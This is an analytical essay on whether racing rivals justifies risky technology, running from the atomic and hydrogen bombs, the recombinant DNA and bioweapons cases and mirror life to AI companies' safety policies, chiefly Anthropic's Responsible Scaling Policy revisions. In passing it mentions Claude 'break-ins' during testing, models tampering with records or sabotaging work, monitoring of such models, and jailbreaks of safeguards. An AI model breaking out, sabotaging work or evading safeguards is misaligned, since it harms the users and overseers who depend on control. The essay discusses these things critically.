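By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German nuclear program would not produce a bomb. The British had a spy in German scientific publishing and could easily follow Heisenberg's movements. The physicist Rudolf Peierls had read the German journals and found no sign of a project large enough to occupy many scientists. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American program, the Manhattan Project, also thought a German bomb unlikely, but he would not rely on that conclusion while any definite possibility of one remained. This was prudent in early 1944, but it was useless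 as a rule for deciding when to stop racing, because hardly any evidence could have ruled out a German bomb before the Allies occupied Germany. The first American test came about 18 months after the British reached their conclusion.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, joined the project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. He left on Christmas Eve 1944, after it became clear that Germany didn't have one. Wellerstein says he was the only scientist to do so. Rotblat recalled in *Rotblat Account* that those who stayed most often gave scientific curiosity as their reason. Others hoped the bomb would end the war with Japan or feared for their careers, and he thought the majority had no moral scruples about the work.

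In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders draws two rules from this history. Anyone who justifies a dangerous project by pointing to a rival should keep checking how close the rival is and write down in advance the conditions for stopping. Groves's caution suggests that the second rule should also cover how much evidence will be enough to show that those conditions have been met.

The first rule matters for AI because the people who report on rivals often have an interest in what they report. Rendall and colleagues point out that much of the lobbying about a Chinese race to superintelligence comes from the American technology industry. They compare it to past cases in which groups with inside information exaggerated foreign threats. That doesn't show that the industry is insincere or wrong; Compton, for example, was sincere, and until 1942 he may not have been far wrong.

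### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough heat to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran Los Alamos, saw no choice but to continue because of Germany, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. In the meantime they had the risk calculated, a precaution that required only a few physicists while everyone else carried on.

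The calculation compares how fast fusing nuclei heat the air with how fast electrons in the hot air radiate energy away. If the air loses energy faster than fusion supplies it, the reaction dies out. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set this out in a report dated 1946. Where they were uncertain, for instance about how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, they made the assumption most favorable to ignition. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains was lowest, at about 1.6, near 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than the inside of an exploding fission bomb.

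The 1946 report nevertheless ended by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support. Häggström takes this as evidence that the people in charge went ahead with Trinity, the first bomb test, without being sure it was safe. But the test was in July 1945, so the report is weak evidence of what they believed at the time. Horgan reports in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* that Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, later insisted there had been "no chance whatever" of such a fire.

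Compton gave a different account. In an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959, he said he would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million. He said the calculated chance was slightly less. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

The figure of three in a million is doubtful. The physicist Adrian Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced it (*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*). The 1946 report compares energy gains with losses and gives no probability. Kent also notes that Compton apparently never corrected Buck's article, so Compton probably did say something of the kind. Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, which is a ninth as high.

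Compton described an absolute limit when he told Buck that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. He had hidden the reactor's danger from the university, so he seems to have thought that a rival could justify risking a city but not the world. Nobody can know whether he would have kept to this limit, because his colleagues' calculations gave him no reason to stop and Germany surrendered two months before the test.

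### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than many American officials had expected. Some scientists and officials wanted to respond with a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisory committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, for its opinion.

All eight members at the meeting advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Six, including Oppenheimer, thought the United States should never build it, because it could destroy whole populations and had no purely military use. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors because other countries would probably detect a test. The committee also recommended making more fission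 bombs, so the country would still have had nuclear weapons for its defense.

The majority had considered that the Soviet Union might build a hydrogen bomb anyway. They argued that building an American one would not prevent this, and that the existing stock of fission bombs could deter an attack. President Harry Truman was not convinced. At a meeting on January 31, 1950, he asked whether the Russians could build the weapon. When his advisers said yes, he decided within minutes to go ahead.

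Truman was right that the Soviet Union was working on a hydrogen bomb. Soviet physicists had been studying the idea since the mid-1940s, and in 1948 Andrei Sakharov thought of a workable design, though it could not reach the power the Americans had in mind. The United States tested a full hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested Sakharov's bomb in August 1953 and a weapon comparable to the American one in November 1955.

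Whether the United States could safely have waited to develop the hydrogen bomb is still disputed. The physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that it could. In the alternative history he thought most likely, the Americans start their program only after the Soviet test of 1953 and still get a full hydrogen bomb at about the same time as the Soviet Union. The balance of power in 1953 supports his argument. The United States then had more than a thousand fission bombs, about ten times as many as the Soviet Union, and had tested one more powerful than the device in the 1953 Soviet test.

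But waiting would probably not have prevented a Soviet bomb. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. York's argument is convincing on the narrower point that waiting would not have endangered the United States. It had a large enough lead to wait for evidence of what its rival was doing, although a later start would also have meant relying on its scientists to solve a hard problem quickly.

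### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

Biologists faced a similar decision in the 1970s, but without an enemy. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumors in hamsters, and Berg postponed the experiment after other scientists objected that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses.

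About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to lift most of the moratorium. In its place they recommended stricter containment for experiments with higher estimated risk, much as laboratories already did for dangerous microbes. They also wanted researchers to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and they agreed that a few of the most dangerous experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules on this basis in 1976 and relaxed them as experience showed that most of the work was safer than scientists had feared.

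As far as anyone knows, every laboratory respected the moratorium. It lasted only about seven months, and few laboratories could do the experiments. The rivals were other academic biologists, who had also stopped, so a scientist who waited risked little more than a delay in publishing. The organizers could also offer a way to resume the work.

Conditions changed once there was money to be made. Stephen Hall's *Invisible Frontiers* (1987) describes how three teams raced to make human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard team was copying the natural human gene. American rules required the highest level of containment for this work, so in 1978 the team had to take its experiment to a military laboratory in England, where contamination ruined it. Genentech, a new company, built its gene from chemicals, which the strictest rules didn't cover, and won the race that summer.

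The rules therefore slowed a careful team down, but the public was no worse off, because Genentech's method avoided the danger the rules were meant to control. A company that knows exactly which hazard a rule addresses can sometimes find a method that is both safer and faster.

### Biological weapons after 1969

Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar conference. The other participants did not know that the Soviet government had recently set up a secret organization, later known as Biopreparat, to use the new genetics for weapons.

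A few years earlier, in November 1969, President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons without waiting for any other country to do the same, and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. He allowed research on defenses such as vaccines to continue. The United States gave up little, because germs act slowly and unpredictably on a battlefield and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon's advisers also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

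In 1972 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union expanded its program anyway, eventually employing tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the program was only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

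Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The mistake resembles Compton's about Germany, except that the Americans had publicly announced they were stopping. Without inspections, the announcement did little to convince people who expected a trick.

The violation doesn't seem to have given the Soviet Union a usable advantage. There is no good evidence that it ever used in war any of the weapons it developed after 1972. It could not threaten anyone with a secret arsenal without admitting that it had broken the treaty. Any large attack would have risked nuclear retaliation, and a contagious disease such as smallpox could have spread back to Soviet cities. The violation also led to the deaths of Soviet citizens in the leak at Sverdlovsk.

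According to Alibek, the Soviet program could produce smallpox virus by the ton. An accident with a contagious strain could have been far worse than the anthrax accident, because anthrax rarely spreads between people. American restraint avoided adding another program that could have had accidents, but it did not protect the world from the danger of the Soviet one.

The case shows that a rival can cheat on a large scale without gaining influence over the country that held back, but it supports only limited conclusions about AI. A country can profit from a powerful AI system every day, by selling it or using it for research, without attacking anyone. A secret lead in AI would probably be much more useful than a secret store of anthrax.

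### Mirror life

The most recent case began in December 2024, when 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating *mirror life*. Many molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or a right hand. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognize many germs by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect such a bacterium. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. The scientists feared that it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and that nobody could remove it from the environment once it had spread.

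They called for an end to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria unless convincing evidence showed that the danger was not real, and asked funders not to support it. Some of them had worked toward creating such bacteria, including the biologist Kate Adamala, who gave up her project. They thought a mirror bacterium was probably at least ten years away. They did not object to making individual mirror-image molecules, some of which could be useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

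Scientists discussed the proposal at a meeting in Asilomar in February 2025, fifty years after the original conference, and later that year in Paris and Manchester. Most agreed that nobody should build a mirror bacterium, but they disagreed about where to stop on the way to one. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that make proteins, and a mirror-image ribosome would be useful for producing drugs but also a major step toward a living mirror cell. The Chinese chemist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, argued that broad restrictions would block valuable research to guard against a danger that was still distant.

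No country or company was known to be racing to create mirror life when the scientists issued their warning. The scientists were asking people to give up something that did not yet exist and that nobody could sell, so restraint has been easy so far. It will be harder if a company wants to make profitable drugs with a mirror ribosome, or if one government suspects another of making a weapon.

### Comparing the cases

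| Case | Precaution | Rival feared | What the rival was doing | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results, 1939 | Withholding publication | Germany; for Joliot, Columbia | Germany had no official program; Columbia had similar results | Joliot published, and governments took notice |
| Fission results, 1940 | Review before publication | Germany | Researching reactors on a small scale | Secrecy largely held |
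| Chicago reactor, 1942 | A remote site | Germany | Had given up on building a bomb | The reactor ran safely in the city |
| Atomic bomb, 1943–45 | Stopping once Germany was out of the race | Germany | Continuing modest research | Work continued, and one scientist left |
| Trinity test, 1945 | Calculating whether the air could ignite | Germany, until May 1945 | Had surrendered | The test went ahead safely |
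| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Not building it | Soviet Union | Working on its own | Both countries built it |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A pause, then graded containment | Other laboratories | Also pausing, except for a secret Soviet weapons program | The pause held, and research resumed under rules |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Giving them up | Soviet Union | Secretly expanding its program | The United States kept to its decision |
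| Mirror life, since 2024 | Not building it | None known | No known effort to race ahead | Wide support, with disputes about earlier steps |

Restraint was easiest where few people could do the work, they had little to lose by holding back, and they suspected no enemy. The early work on recombinant DNA and mirror life met all three conditions. Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons suggests that having little to lose may matter most, because he had good reason to distrust the Soviet Union. Truman thought the United States would lose a great deal by holding back on the hydrogen bomb, and he rejected restraint even though the country was well ahead.

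Frontier AI meets none of these conditions well. Several companies in at least two countries can develop it, waiting could cost them billions of dollars, and each can see that the others are continuing. In these respects it resembles the hydrogen bomb more than recombinant DNA. But AI developers can take cheaper precautions than stopping, and some of these can be carried out alongside the main work, as the calculation before Trinity was.

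Governments and scientists also overestimated some rivals and underestimated others. The Americans feared a German bomb for years after Germany had given up, and then failed for years to discover the size of the Soviet biological program. Always assuming the worst would have avoided the second mistake but prolonged the first. Better information would have helped with both, although the British had good information about Germany in 1943 and Groves did not act on it.

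These cases are too few to support a general law about restraint. If a moratorium that required little sacrifice had only a 37% chance of holding, three in a row would still all hold about 5% of the time. A record of three successes out of three is therefore consistent with a fairly low success rate. The cases are also not independent, because Fermi, Teller and Compton each appear in several of the nuclear ones, and the organizers of later biological meetings deliberately imitated Asilomar.

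These examples are also an uneven selection, because historians write about dramatic decisions, while a scientist who quietly drops a dangerous idea may leave no record. Restraint could therefore be more common than the examples suggest. The record is also misleading about danger, because if a nuclear explosion had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would have survived to write about it.

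## Whether "someone less careful would build it anyway" excuses the builder

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, and his wife has to work although their children are small, which strains the whole family. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George refuses because he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the research will continue without George, and that the next candidate would pursue it with more zeal.

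The philosopher Bernard Williams invented George for *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. Smart defended utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone. On that view George should take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons would advance more slowly, but Williams disagreed.

Williams was attacking *negative responsibility*, the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. If George accepts it, the other chemist's plans determine what George must do with his own life, and he should take the job only if the other man would pursue the work zealously. His opposition to chemical weapons becomes one more preference to add to the total, although it is one of the commitments that make him who he is. Williams thought people who reasoned this way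 would lose their integrity.

In a second example, a traveler called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty people. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots the twentieth. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, but he denied that Jim would be making the soldiers kill if he refused, and said the captain would be lying if he responded to a refusal with "you leave me with no alternative."

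A developer that could lower the chance of human extinction would be closer to Jim's position than to George's, because so many lives would depend on its choice. But Jim knows what the soldiers will do, while a developer has to guess what its rivals will do and how much more dangerous they are. Williams's argument that integrity is a reason to refuse also applies more to the staff than to their employer, because a company has no conscience of its own.

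### The premises

AI companies now use a version of the older chemist's argument about themselves. It has three premises:

1. If this developer doesn't build the technology, another one will, at about the same time.
2. The other developer would take less care, so the outcome would be worse.
3. A developer may take part in something dangerous if taking part makes the outcome better.

It follows that this developer may build the technology. Williams disputed the third premise. Most of the argument about AI concerns the first two, which are factual.

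A developer can make things better on the whole by taking part and still be responsible for the harm its technology does. People often also conclude that the developer isn't to blame, since the harm would have happened anyway, but this doesn't follow from the premises, which are about whether taking part makes things better.

### Small shares and replacements

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) discussed this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He observed that most people don't take "if I don't do it, someone else will" very seriously, but it is hard to refute if only consequences count. He treated it as one of several arguments that a single person's act is unimportant.

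One of his examples, described in Pomona College's course notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), concerns a hundred bandits who raid a village. In the first raid, each bandit eats one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. In the second, each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but they all go hungry, as before. Glover concluded that when harm adds up like this, each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of it. An AI company that slightly speeds up a dangerous race therefore can't excuse itself by saying that its contribution is too small to notice.

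The bean example doesn't settle George's case, however, because the villagers lose just as many beans if one bandit stays at home and a spare bandit takes his place. Glover's best point about such cases is that an act may have indirect effects, which he called *spirals*. If one bandit refuses to go, for example, the spare may refuse too.

Williams considered whether George's choice might influence others, but dismissed this because George isn't a public figure and his colleagues have probably made up their minds. The influence of a leading AI company is harder to dismiss, because governments and rivals watch what it does. But Williams also noted that people copy a precedent even when their own situation is different, so a careful company that enters a race may encourage others to enter without the same care.

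Later philosophers have disagreed about how much replacement matters. William MacAskill argued in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014) that someone who takes a harmful job does little extra harm if another person would have filled it, and may do more good by giving away the salary. Christopher Kutz took nearly the opposite view in *Complicity* (2000), using the example of the airmen who bombed Dresden in 1945. So many planes flew that no single crew made a difference to the firestorm, but Kutz held each airman accountable for what they did together because each had intentionally taken part.

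MacAskill's argument helps us decide what to do, and Kutz's helps us decide who is accountable for it, so both can be right about the same person. But the airmen shared a plan, whereas rival AI companies are trying to beat one another. Kutz's view therefore applies more clearly to the people inside one company than to the companies as a group.

### Justified but still answerable

In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a Minnesota court separated the question of whether an act was justified from the question of who should pay for the damage. A steamship was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a violent storm began. The crew kept the ship tied to the dock and replaced the ropes as they wore out, while the waves threw the hull against the dock. The court agreed that leaving would have been foolish, but it still made the shipowner pay $500 for the damage because the crew had saved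 the ship at the dock owner's expense.

An AI developer could be in the same position. Suppose it builds a model because it correctly believes a rival would be twice as dangerous, and the model then helps somebody start an epidemic. The decision to build may have been justified, but the victims were harmed by it while the developer earned revenue from it. The developer would still owe them compensation and a full account of what went wrong, even though the rival would have been more dangerous.

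The excuse also covers only the risks a developer has to take to stay ahead of somebody worse. Saunders applies this test to individual actions. He defines racing as doing something that would otherwise be bad for other people and justifying it by the need to win. If the action doesn't help the developer win, the justification fails, even if the developer was right to enter the race.

Many precautions barely slow a developer down in a race. Checking the test configuration that led to Claude's break-ins would not have let a rival overtake Anthropic. A developer that uses this excuse has a particular reason to take such precautions, because its whole case is that it is more careful than the others, and every avoidable accident weakens that case.

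### Whether somebody else really would

People acting on this argument have added to the number of competitors, which the first premise treats as fixed. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that AI was almost certainly coming anyway and that it would be good if somebody other than Google built it first. They helped found OpenAI that year. In 2021 a group of OpenAI staff left to start Anthropic, which has pitched itself as the more responsible company ever since, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Musk founded xAI in 2023 as what he considered a safer alternative.

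Newcomers can also make older companies hurry. Google had built chatbots before ChatGPT appeared but had kept them from most of the public. It launched Bard within four months of ChatGPT's release. Google might have released a chatbot soon anyway, so this is only suggestive evidence of how much time the world lost.

A small increase in risk from competition can outweigh the benefit of a more careful developer. Suppose the existing developers would create a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a newcomer with a 30% chance of leading would halve that risk if it led. Its entry would lower the total risk to 17%, but if the extra competition raised every developer's risk by more than 3 percentage points, the world would be safer without it.

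A rival who would build the technology "at about the same time" might still be a year or two behind, and that gap can matter. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, weighs the harm of a year's delay in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, he estimates that another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks this would be easy, at least for the first few years. So if a less careful rival would take two years longer, staying out could be the safer choice.

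The strength of this excuse also depends on how likely the rival is to go ahead. In Carlsmith's example of two countries, the risk of extinction is 50% if the first country rushes to build superintelligence and gets there first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the competitor is certain to rush, the first country lowers the risk by 10 percentage points by getting there first. If the competitor would have held back, rushing raises the risk by 40 points.

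Assume for simplicity that the first country always wins if it rushes. If p is the probability that its competitor rushes, holding back leads to a risk of

60% × p + 10% × (1 − p)

This is below 50% as long as p is below 80%. A country that also cares who is in charge afterwards would rush at lower odds, but the excuse still depends on the country being fairly sure that its rival will go ahead.

### Whether the builder really is more careful

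In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, a letter to staff at the leading companies, Yoshua Bengio (2026) complains that each American company claims to be the only one that would deploy the technology morally. If believing yourself more careful were enough to justify racing, the least careful company would be justified too, since it probably doesn't think of itself as the least careful.

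The people who judge the evidence for this excuse also benefit from accepting it. Fortune reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026. Researchers can also have emotional reasons to dismiss risks. Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, says he spent years playing down warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm.

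Saunders wants at least some of the decision-makers to have no conflict of interest. He distrusts even those who have worked for years to make a system safe, because they find it hard to think critically about how it could fail. He also wants a margin for error, and suggests that the benefits of a dangerous action might have to be ten times its harms. In the example above, the newcomer's care reduced the risk by 3 percentage points. By Saunders's standard, it could enter only if it was confident that the extra competition would add no more than 0.3 points.

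That rule is sensible for someone considering founding a new AI company. It is harder to apply to a company already at the frontier, because dropping out is also a risky act and may be irreversible. Saunders says he fears the harm from action more than the harm from inaction when failures are unrecoverable. But if the premises are true, people could die because a careful company dropped out.

A careful builder also loses control of what it invents. Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* describes a weapons designer whose country faces an imminent attack. She has a good reason to design the weapon, but the design will still exist after the war, when someone else may use it to do unjustified harm. The philosopher John Forge argues that all weapons research is wrong and unjustified. That is too strong for AI, which has many peaceful uses, but AI designs can also spread beyond their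 inventors' control. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in September 2024, and four months later DeepSeek released a similar one that anyone could download.

### The case for careful developers at the frontier

Anthropic has a better argument than the older chemist did. George could only have done the same harmful work more slowly, while Anthropic hopes to change how other companies develop AI. Its researchers can study the most capable models directly, and other companies can't easily dismiss a safeguard as impractical if it works in a successful product. If powerful AI is coming anyway, Anthropic would rather have safety-minded developers at the frontier than leave it to developers who don't worry about safety.

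There is some evidence of this influence. Anthropic published its first policy on catastrophic risks in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Governments were pressing all three companies for such plans at the time, so the later frameworks can't be credited to Anthropic alone.

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years there and at OpenAI. In a series of posts, he said that neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't taken in how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood this but felt they had to build the technology themselves because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private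 company.

Coxon argued that rushing to solve alignment requires extraordinary confidence that no better course is available, and he believed there was one. He thought the Hugging Face attack had made it more feasible for American companies to agree to slow down, but that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models. He didn't claim that his colleagues were insincere or that their safety work was fake.

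Evan Hubinger, who put the extinction risk above 10%, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Stanciuc reported that Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it didn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. According to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to keep building. So the three men disagreed less about the danger than about how to respond to it.

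Hubinger's position is consistent, because a person who expects others to build superintelligence anyway can reasonably stay to work on the unsolved problem. But his reply weakens the second premise, because a company can be more careful than its rivals and still have no idea how to make the technology safe.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main objection is that no team could build superintelligence safely with present methods. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, they write that observers grade Anthropic on a curve, and that even the more cautious companies are reckless by the standards of a normal industry. Suppose they are right, and the risk is 95% with a careful builder and 99% with a careless one. A careful company that won the race would then lower the risk by only 4 percentage points, and would do far more good by helping to stop it.

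Most experts put the risk much lower, and at lower levels the difference between builders can matter a great deal. But part of the objection holds at any level of risk. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a company that feels forced to race should be begging world leaders to end the race. This is a fair test of whether the company believes its own excuse. Anthropic has called for pacing and for ways to verify it. In 2024, however, it persuaded California's lawmakers to drop SB 1047's proposed new state body, which could have employed AI experts. Saunders criticizes Anthropic for this but gives it some credit for judging the amended bill workable.

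### Leaving and staying

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways for one developer to hold back. It can *burn a lead*, slowing down without falling behind, or *drop out of the race* and let others pass. One reason he lists for dropping out is much like George's. A developer may decide that it is unacceptable to be the one who destroys humanity, even if somebody else is going to do it. A company that drops out can also spend more of its money on safety research that everyone can use.

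He doesn't say that any company should drop out now. The remaining developers would still pose the danger, and restraint can help authoritarian governments catch up. But he criticizes people who accept that humanity might need a slowdown to survive and still reject one, writing that in those scenarios "our plan is to die".

In his letter of October 8, Bengio told individual researchers who put safety first to leave their companies. He admits there are real reasons to stay, since staff have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he thinks their safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He wants them to help build safer AI elsewhere, including at LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, to which Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million. He is therefore recruiting as well as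 advising, although he doesn't answer to shareholders.

The obvious objection, which reverses George's problem, is that if the staff who care most about safety leave, the company may replace them with people who care less. How serious this is depends on the job. A pretraining researcher like Coxon makes models more capable, so his departure is unlikely to make the company more dangerous, even if it finds a replacement. Someone who can stop a risky test, or who would notice a model tampering with its records, does more harm by leaving.

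A safety researcher can also do similar work from outside. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR shortly before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face partly through luck. If Anthropic hires a competent successor, his move adds an outside inspector with little loss of safety inside the company.

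Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI, suggests that employees look at how their company treats them. The warning signs he lists include managers who withhold information, bad decisions that nobody corrects, and leaders who aren't accountable to anyone. He thinks the safest default for an employee who sees these signs is to leave, as Rotblat did. Employees without information or influence can't do much to make the company more careful, so they no longer have the best reason to stay.

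## Company promises that depend on what competitors do

A developer that fears losing its lead can make a *conditional commitment*, promising to take a precaution if its rivals do too. The developer gives up little if they refuse, and the promise may give them a reason to agree. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all included conditions about competitors in their safety policies.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

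Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on laboratory biosafety levels. Level 1 was for models with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Level 2 was for the chatbots of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities. Level 3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with a search engine or a textbook, or that could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined.

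Each level required its own safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach a level before that level's safeguards were ready.

The promise had an exception, however. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, point out that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, of October 2024, extended the exception to any developer that passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. An ordinary competitor's actions could now free Anthropic from its promise, although Anthropic said it would then press the US government to act. The exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting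 the many people who thought the promise to pause was binding.

Version 2.2, from May 2025, narrowed the Level 3 security standard so that Anthropic no longer had to protect its models against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic activated the Level 3 safeguards the same month. Relaxing a standard just before having to meet it invites suspicion, but Anthropic had a plausible explanation. The danger at that level came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and they were more likely to get past the safeguards with a trick, called a *jailbreak*, than to obtain a stolen model.

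### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026. The main reason it gave, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), was that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in an announcement the same day. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Some of the strongest safeguards also seemed impossible for one company to put in place alone. The research institute RAND had described its highest security standard as "currently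 not possible".

Critics can point to the timing. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to develop a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that possibility was becoming hard to rule out. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a much higher one and dropped the duty to produce the case.

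Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| What the models can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic scientific training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as Level 3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
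| Help expert teams make new kinds | Apply those safeguards to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security against hackers backed by states |
| Sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Report on the models' abilities and behavior, and on how it monitors them | A strong argument that they won't make a later catastrophe much more likely |
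| Dramatically speed up AI research | Record and monitor all critical development work, and research better security | A strong argument that states, company insiders and the models themselves won't cause a catastrophe |

The company also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals. It describes the goals as public targets rather than hard commitments.

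Anthropic promises to delay in only two situations, both of which depend on competitors. The first is when it has a significant lead, as described at the start of this report. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has a *highly capable* model, or is about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match those competitors' safeguards and delay until it does. It separately promises to make a significant effort to match any single competitor's better safeguard if the burden would be no greater than it was for the competitor, but it doesn't promise to delay for this.

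That leaves out the case the objection is about, in which a close rival has weak safeguards. In that case, Anthropic mostly owes an explanation. If it thinks the risk from the whole industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that others pose risks anyway, it has to publish a comparison with its competitors and describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board, have to approve the report.

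Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors didn't have similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, and allowed the trust to request outside reviews of its risk reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page on December 2.

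The two promises to delay apply only to highly capable models. Under version 3.4, a model counts as highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. It does so if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, a ninefold gain. At double the speed, two such years of progress would fit into one, for a gain of 81 times (9 × 9).

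On November 9, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet this threshold. The next day, it told investors in a filing that the company had met it. Anthropic based the decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026).

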